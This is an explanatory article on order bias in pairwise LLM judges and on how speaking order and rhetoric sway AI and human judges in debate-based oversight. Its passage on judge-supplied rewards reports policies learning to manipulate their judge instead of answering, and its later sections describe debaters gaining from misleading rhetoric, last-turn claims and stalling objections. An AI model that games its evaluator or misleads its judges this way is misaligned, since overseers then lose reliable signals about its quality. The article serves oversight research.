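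A developer who had recorded the order could add an order term in the same way, without guessing which feature the imbalance had favored. This should work because the order effect is separate from the policy's probabilities, but the *BA-DPO* experiments didn't test it.

Methods that look for individual wrong labels may help much less with order imbalance. In a simpler simulation, Luo and colleagues compared random label reversals with reversals tied to an irrelevant feature. Ordinary DPO's error in the direction of the learned preference was 0.383 with random reversals and 0.591 with feature-related reversals. With correct labels, the error would have been about 0.15 in both cases. The best correction reduced the 0.591 only to 0.566.

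### Using a pairwise judge as the reward

When a pairwise judge supplies the reward directly, order bias can affect every update. Suppose a policy writes eight equally good responses to a prompt, and the judge compares each pair once, with the lower-numbered response first. Response 1 then comes first in all seven of its comparisons, and response 8 always comes second. If the order bias is 1, response 1 wins 73% of its comparisons on average and response 8 wins 27%. Training would then make response 1 more likely and response 8 less likely, even though they are equally good.

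These errors add noise, but they cancel over many prompts because a response's number is unrelated to its content. Judging both orders would give every response an expected win rate of 50%.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes two ways to compare responses in both orders. One compares every response with every other, which takes 56 judgments for eight responses. The other picks one response at random and compares the rest with it, which takes 14. Jia and colleagues also compared responses with a randomly chosen one, but did not test biased rewards against debiased ones.

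If the policy's response always comes first against a fixed reference answer, all its responses get the same advantage, so the order bias alone doesn't favor any style of response. But it does make the reward less sensitive to quality. When the response and the reference are equally good, a small improvement raises the win rate by 21% less with an order bias of 1 than with no bias, and by 58% less with a bias of 2. Some training algorithms rescale the rewards, which can restore the size of the updates, but the useful signal is still weaker relative to the noise.

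Averaging probabilities over both orders doesn't fix this loss of sensitivity, and it might also create an incentive to confuse the judge. Suppose a response is worse than its opponent by 2, so an unbiased judge would prefer it 12% of the time. If the judge has an order bias of 2 on that pair, the response's average win rate rises to 26%.

A weak policy could therefore earn more reward by writing responses that make the judge rely more on order. Averaging log-odds would remove this incentive, provided the judge's probabilities were accurate. The incentive follows from the formula, but none of the experiments described here tests whether policies learn to exploit it.

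Some developers avoid pairwise rewards when training the policy. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for visual generation, reports that Qwen3.5 9B was inconsistent on 54.7% of pairs when the two outputs were swapped, although its accuracy was similar in both orders. The paper warns that such a judge could give contradictory rewards for the same two outputs. Its own reward model learns from pairwise preferences but scores one output at a time during policy training.

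### A judge's test score doesn't predict the policy

Reducing a judge's order bias can improve its test score but doesn't guarantee a better policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how well judges' test scores predicted the results of training. In this Meta study, the reference judge was a large model, gpt-oss-120b. Smaller judges were trained on its verdicts and then supplied the rewards for training policies. The reference judge also evaluated the policies as they trained.

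Most of the experiments used judges that scored one response at a time. Some wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a score. Agreement with the reference judge, measured on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, turned out to be a poor guide:

| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement with the reference judge | What happened to the policies' reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as training continued |
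| 14B, no reasoning, given detailed criteria | 89.7 | Fell as training continued |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples from the reference judge | 86.0 | Fell as training continued |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge's examples | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The last two judges had almost the same agreement, but the policies trained with them changed in opposite directions. By the end of training, each judge gave its own policies nearly the highest possible score.

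When the researchers read 100 responses from one of the policies whose scores had risen, they found that it consistently manipulated the judge instead of answering the request. The same tactics also worked on GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. Neither agreement with the reference judge nor the reference judge's own scores had shown how good the policy was.

Liu and colleagues also trained two 8B pairwise judges. Each response's reward was its average win rate against the other responses to the same prompt. The judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of verdicts, but the policy trained with it learned to exploit it and scored poorly with the reference judge. The reasoning judge agreed on 94.8% of verdicts, and the policy trained with it scored highly with the reference judge.

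That policy also won by deception, beating the benchmark's baselines more than 95% of the time with GPT-4.1 as the judge. After an adjustment for style, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, close to OpenAI's o3. The experiment was small because pairwise training took about six times as long as training with individual scores.

The study compared types of judge, not ways of handling order, so it can't show how much order bias would change a policy. But a flip rate has the same weakness as an agreement score, because it is measured on a fixed set of responses, while training pushes the policy towards responses that the judge overrates. A judge whose verdicts never flip on the test set could still reward the policy for responses that manipulate it in either order.

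### When the evaluator has an order bias

Order bias can also distort the comparison used to decide whether training worked. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini preferred the second of two equally good news summaries 76% of the time. If a developer used this model to compare two equally good policies, the new policy would appear to win 76% of the time if its output always came second, and only 24% of the time if it always came first.

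Order bias could hide a real improvement in the same way. Suppose an unbiased evaluator would prefer the new policy 60% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini's order bias, the new policy would win about 32% of comparisons when shown first and 83% when shown second. Randomizing the order would give 57%, which correctly favors the new policy but understates the gain, so the developer would need nearly twice as many comparisons to detect it as with an unbiased evaluator.

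The usual precautions are to randomize the order or judge every pair both ways. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked answers from five models. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, so the researchers randomized the order for every judgment. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes judging each pair in both orders, adding up the scores, and splitting the win if the totals are equal.

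Developers can also measure how much of a judge's score comes from order. Let s(X, Y) be the score in favor of the first response when X comes first. Kirin split this into two parts:

- content: ½[s(X, Y) − s(Y, X)]
- order: ½[s(X, Y) + s(Y, X)]

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the content part and leaves the order part unchanged. In Kirin's small network, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part, so testing the network with the preferred response always first had exaggerated its accuracy.

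Balancing the order of answers during evaluation doesn't help if the evaluator has already learned a false preference from imbalanced labels. Suppose a policy learns to use headings because of order imbalance in the labels, and a reward model trained on the same labels evaluates it. The reward model will give the trained policy's answers higher scores, whichever answer it scores first. Collecting new judgments in balanced order would be a better test, as would counting headings before and after training.

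## How do order and framing affect who wins an AI debate?

Order and framing can both change who wins a debate. AI judges often favor one position in the order. People may favor whoever speaks first, although the main evidence comes from comparisons in which the stories differed as well as the order. Rhetorical techniques can also sway people towards the side that uses them. Randomizing the order stops position from helping one side on average, but debaters still choose their own words and can learn which ones sway the judge.

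### Listing order and speaking order

A debate has three kinds of order:

- which answer the judge sees listed first, usually with the label "A"
- which debater speaks first
- which debater speaks last

Speaking order affects the arguments themselves, because a later speaker can respond to an earlier one, while listing order affects only how they are displayed. In a sequential debate, the debaters take turns, so whoever speaks last can make a claim that the opponent has no chance to answer. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write their arguments for each round without seeing the other's, so neither speaks first or last, but the transcript still shows one argument above the other.

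Listing order is easier to test than speaking order because researchers can swap the two sides of a simultaneous debate without changing any of the arguments. They have to generate a new debate to reverse the speaking order of a sequential one, and the new arguments might change the verdict by themselves.

The benefit of speaking first is also hard to separate from the benefit of speaking last, because when two debaters take equal turns, whoever speaks first never speaks last. If the first speaker wins 60% of evenly matched debates, speaking first might add 10 percentage points to a debater's win rate and speaking last nothing, or speaking first might add 15 points and speaking last 5. Giving the first speaker an extra closing turn would help to separate the two, but would also give that side more words.

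### AI judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations. A program checked the quotations against the text. The debaters argued simultaneously in each of three rounds.

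Khan and colleagues showed each transcript to the AI judges twice, swapping the answers and debaters the second time. This tested the order in which the answers were listed, not the order in which the debaters spoke. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias and GPT-4-Turbo a smaller one. The base version of GPT-4, before chat training, always chose "A". GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when its verdict flipped, but in 25% of cases it was more than 98% confident both times. They therefore recommend judging every debate in both orders.

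Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, came to a different conclusion. They tested four AI judges on nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and science questions. The judges also had a position bias, which was larger in debates than when they answered the questions directly. But using both orders wasn't significantly more accurate than using one random order, so the researchers suggest that randomizing is enough.

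When Khan and colleagues used a single order, they always listed the correct answer first, as they told Kenton and colleagues privately. A judge biased towards the first answer would then look more accurate than it was. Kenton and colleagues instead randomized the position of the correct answer from the start.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 in log-odds, and the judge's order bias adds 1 to whichever answer comes first:

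| How the researchers order the answers | Judge's measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer always first | 88% |
| Random order | 69% |
| Both orders, counting each verdict separately | 69% |

Judging both orders corrects a large error in the top row but only improves precision in the middle row. Kenton and colleagues found slightly less variance with both orders.

Despite their result, a second judgment may still help with labeling, because averaging the two probabilities before picking a winner could make each label more reliable. The researchers also generated new debates for the reverse order, so they couldn't measure how often swapping the order of the same arguments would flip the verdict.

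Kenton and colleagues also tested speaking order by comparing simultaneous debates with sequential ones. In the sequential version, one debater always read the other's latest argument before replying and had the last word. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two formats, which the researchers took as a sign that this debater's advantage was unimportant.

However, average accuracy is a poor test of that advantage, because speaking last can have a large effect on who wins and almost none on the average. Suppose speaking last adds 0.5 to a side's log-odds of winning, and the truthful side's log-odds would otherwise be 1. The judge will be right 82% of the time when the truthful side speaks last and 62% when it speaks first. The average is 72%, compared with 73% if order had no effect.

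There is less evidence on newer judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked six models from 2025 and 2026 to judge four sequential debates about detective stories. The models chose the first speaker in 9 of their 24 verdicts. GPT-4.1 Mini chose the second speaker all four times. GPT-5.4 identified the culprit all four times, siding twice with the first speaker and twice with the second. The researchers didn't repeat any of these debates with the speaking order reversed, so we can't tell from the verdicts how much order mattered.

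### Human judges

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to test human judges. They analyzed verdicts from 369 participants, who each read one debate without seeing the original story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, first to set out facts, then to argue its case and finally to rebut the other side. Participants earned a small bonus if they sided with the debater who accused the culprit.

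Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 people who judged the four debates without rhetorical manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Another way to present these results is to ask how often the first speaker won:

| Debates | First speaker won when right | First speaker won when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 59% |
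| Without rhetorical manipulation | 75% | 68% |

The first speaker won nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Overall, the participants were right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

This looks like a strong advantage for speaking first, but each story had only one speaking order. The truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The comparison between orders is therefore also a comparison between stories, and accuracy varied widely between them. These figures cover the participants who explained their verdicts:

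| Story | Truthful side spoke | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% |

The evidence may have been clearer in the top two stories. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the culprit's heels left marks in the carpet. People who relied mainly on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for everyone else. In the bottom two stories combined, people gave physical evidence as their main reason only three times.

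Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between the orders. That calculation treats every participant as a separate test of order, although there were only four stories. If order had no effect and the researchers had assigned it at random, there would have been a one-in-six chance that the two easiest stories both had the truthful side first.

The AI verdicts on the unmanipulated debates give a reason to doubt that the stories alone explain the results. The models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the top two stories and 8 of 12 on the bottom two, so the bottom two, which gave people trouble, weren't harder for the models. This is weak evidence, because the models may have leaned towards the second speaker. On these four debates, 71% of people but only 38% of AI verdicts favored the first speaker. A developer therefore shouldn't use AI judges to estimate whether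 people will favor the first or second speaker.

Even if order was responsible, we can't tell from the study which kind of order effect it was. The first speaker was always "Side A", so people might have preferred that label or the side listed first.

Khan and colleagues found little position bias when people judged their debates. The debates were simultaneous, so the result suggests that listing order matters little to people, but it doesn't rule out an effect of speaking order. The judges were also trained and selected, and they were right 88% of the time, so order was less likely to change their verdicts than it would be in a close debate.

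Judging debates about each story in both speaking orders would largely settle the question. Each story would need several debates in each order, since one unusually good argument could otherwise look like an effect of order.

### First speakers in debates without a judge

Researchers also use "debate" to mean a discussion in which several models try to agree on an answer. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one on multiple-choice questions. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the team's answer.

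The researchers looked at questions on which the stronger and weaker models had given different answers on their own and the pair had then settled on one of the two. The stronger model's answer was chosen 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Across all questions, the pair's accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. These results come from ten pairs of models and four benchmarks, a much broader sample than the four detective stories.

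However, a first-speaker advantage among voting models doesn't show that a judge would have the same bias. These models had no assigned answer to defend and no judge to persuade, so the first speaker could win by getting the others to change their minds and vote with it. In a debate before a judge, the opponent keeps arguing for its own answer, and only the judge's verdict counts.

One of Xu and colleagues' experiments supports this distinction. When they told the stronger model to be less agreeable but still had it speak last, its answer prevailed about 10 points more often, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Part of its disadvantage came from giving in to the others, which a debater with an assigned side isn't supposed to do.

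The effect may also fade in a longer discussion. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral AI character discuss political issues in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three characters' early statements leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. After ten rounds, the closing statements were much the same whatever the order.

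### Why the last speaker can have an advantage

Speaking last can help a debater even if the judge has no order bias. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows this with a mathematical model called feature debate. Each argument reveals one true fact about the world. The judge updates correctly on every fact but can hear only a fixed number of them. The debaters know all the facts, and each scores more the closer the judge's final belief is to its own answer and the further from its opponent's.

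A small example, based on one of their constructions, shows how the last speaker can win. A box contains four light bulbs, all faulty, and the question is whether the number of faulty bulbs is odd or even. The correct answer is "even", but the judge knows only that 1% of bulbs of this kind are faulty. Each debater may make one argument, which can either reveal a faulty bulb or mention something irrelevant.

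Before the debate, the judge expects no faulty bulbs and gives "odd" a 4% chance. Seeing one faulty bulb raises this to 97%, because the other three probably work. Seeing a second lowers it to 2%. The last speaker can therefore always get the result it wants:

| Last speaker | If the opponent reveals a faulty bulb | If the opponent says something irrelevant | Judge's final probability of "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
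| Argues for "even" | Reveals another | Also says something irrelevant | 2% to 4% |
| Argues for "odd" | Says something irrelevant | Reveals a faulty bulb | 97% |

Neither debater lies and the judge makes no errors in reasoning, yet the winner depends entirely on who speaks last.

More generally, suppose one debater wants the judge's final belief to be high, the other wants it to be low, and both play as well as possible. Let L be the final belief if the debater who wants it low speaks last, and H the final belief if the other debater does. L is never greater than H, because the last speaker can adapt to what the opponent has said. Kovařík and Carey prove that if the speaking order is random, any answer from L to H is optimal for a debater. They also prove that the last speaker's expected score is the distance between the two debaters' answers.

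The truth must be at least (H − L) / 2 away from at least one of L and H. A debater could give either as an optimal answer, so the worst error is at least half the gap, or about 47 percentage points in the example. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the speaking order makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from reliably finding the truth.

A small difference between the two orders is much less informative. Suppose the judge had thought each bulb was equally likely to work or be faulty. Two arguments could reveal at most two bulbs, so the judge would stay at 50% in either order and would not learn the answer.

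Order also makes no difference in their model when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, such as separate points for and against buying a car. Each debater presents its strongest points, and the judge adds them up. Speaking last matters more when one argument can change the meaning of another.

Real debates can have effects that the model leaves out. Kovařík and Carey mention that anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on early information, might help the first speaker. This could cancel the benefit of having the last word, so a test that reversed the order might find little change even if both effects were strong. The test also needs repeated, newly generated debates in the same order, since the winner can change simply because the debaters wrote different arguments.

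### Rhetoric that changes the verdict

Liu and colleagues designed their study mainly to test rhetoric. They wrote a plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to a fact from the opening
- fallacies, such as treating a complicated case as a choice between two options
- jargon, which describes ordinary evidence in legal or technical language
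- verbosity, which makes the case longer

They applied each technique to both truthful and untruthful debaters and left the opponent's words unchanged. Overall, this moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using the technique:

| Technique | Shift in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
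| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people judged debates with each one. The estimates are too similar to show which technique works best.

The effect may also have been stronger for the second speaker. The first speaker won 71% of verdicts in the plain debates, 67% when it used a rhetorical technique and 50% when its opponent did. So the second speaker gained 21 points by using a technique, while the first speaker gained nothing. The 71% comes from only four debates, so this difference could be due to something unusual about them.

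Not all of this is strictly framing bias, because some of the rewriting changed the substance. The verbose version added another reason and more facts from the story, which a careful judge could find more convincing.

The researchers also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. They showed each rewritten debate to the six models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the side using the technique and none changed the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The typical effect of these techniques is therefore probably smaller than 8.6 points.

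The same selection makes it hard to say how vulnerable the AI judges were. In the published verdicts, GPT-5.4 was right about all four plain debates but sided with the wrong debater in 23 of the 32 debates in which that debater used one of the techniques. None of the eight attempts on *The Missing Briefcase* changed GPT-5.4's verdict.

Selecting arguments because they sway a judge is a crude version of what training does. The study suggests that arguments chosen because they sway AI judges can sway people too.

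### What a biased judge teaches the debaters

In self-play, copies of the same model argue against each other, and training reinforces the arguments that win. If the speaking order is random, an advantage from speaking first or last helps each side equally often. But the best tactic can still depend on who speaks last, as the light bulb example shows. A debater that can detect that it has the last turn could learn to save a misleading claim for that turn.

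Making the final round simultaneous would remove the difference between the two positions, but each debater could then make claims that the other couldn't answer.

Framing is easier to exploit because a debater can use a rhetorical technique in every debate. Liu and colleagues estimated that their techniques added 0.37 to a side's log-odds of winning. If a debater used them and its opponent, a copy of itself, didn't, the debater would win about 59% of the time. Self-play would reinforce the techniques until both copies used them and neither had an advantage.

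The judge could still become less accurate. Suppose the truthful side leads by 1, and each debater has 50 words left. Using them for another piece of evidence would add 0.3 for the truthful side or 0.1 for its opponent, while using them for a rhetorical technique would add 0.37 for either side. Each debater does better by choosing rhetoric, whatever the other does. When both do so, the truthful side wins 73% of the time, compared with 77% if both had chosen evidence.

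A developer wouldn't notice this from the win rates, because two copies of the same model each win half their debates on average. They would find it by testing the judge on questions with known answers.

Debaters could, for example, exploit a judge's bias toward length. Khan and colleagues found that debaters won more often when they were told to write longer arguments, and that AI judges favored longer arguments even when the quality was lower. They therefore limited each argument to between 70 and 150 words. A word limit works because length is easy to measure, but confidence or jargon would be much harder to limit.

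With those limits in place, rewarding persuasion seems to have helped. Khan and colleagues generated up to 32 versions of each argument and used a model to select the most persuasive. AI judges, including those that played no part in the selection, became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Debaters improved more when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one. The selected arguments also contained more quotations that matched the story, so the judges were rewarding evidence as well as style.

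The benefit was smaller in other settings. Kenton and colleagues selected the most persuasive of four arguments, which made the debaters more likely to win but didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Stronger debaters did lead to more accurate verdicts on reading tasks, where only the debaters could see the text. The trend was less clear when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

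Neither study trained debaters through self-play, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. AI judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, brought no such improvement. This is encouraging evidence for self-play, but a judge can become more accurate overall while still rewarding some misleading rhetoric.

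### Can the opponent expose the trick?

Supporters of debate can reply that the opponent has a strong incentive to point out a misleading argument. If the judge listens, the argument will hurt the debater who made it, and training will discourage such arguments.

Comparisons of debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it, support this reply. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate, whereas more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Kenton and colleagues let a model choose which answer to defend. When the model chose the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to reject that answer if an opponent argued against it. However, having an opponent also made judges slightly more likely to reject correct answers.

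People who notice a rhetorical technique may also resist it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who correctly identified the side using the technique sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so participants may have been more likely to call a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Few participants could tell which side was using a technique. Only 30% identified the technique correctly, and they were no better than the others at identifying the side that used it. About 49% reported noticing bias in the plain debates, compared with 55% in the manipulated ones. A warning from the opponent might help, but the experiment didn't test this, because the opponent's turns stayed the same and never mentioned the technique.

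Extra rounds haven't made AI judges more accurate, even though they should make it easier to expose a trick. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues tried up to six and got the best results from AI judges after one or two. Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as the debate went on. The most common cause of human judges' mistakes in these debates was a weak case from the truthful side, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

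Kovařík and Carey show why exposing a trick can be difficult even for a perfect debater. In one of their examples, the dishonest side raises an unlikely problem that seems to refute the correct answer. The honest side can rebut it, but doing so uses up a turn it could have spent on its own case. If each false objection takes several turns to answer, the dishonest side can keep the debate going until the judge runs out of patience. And if the dishonest side raises the objection in the last turn, the honest side can't answer.
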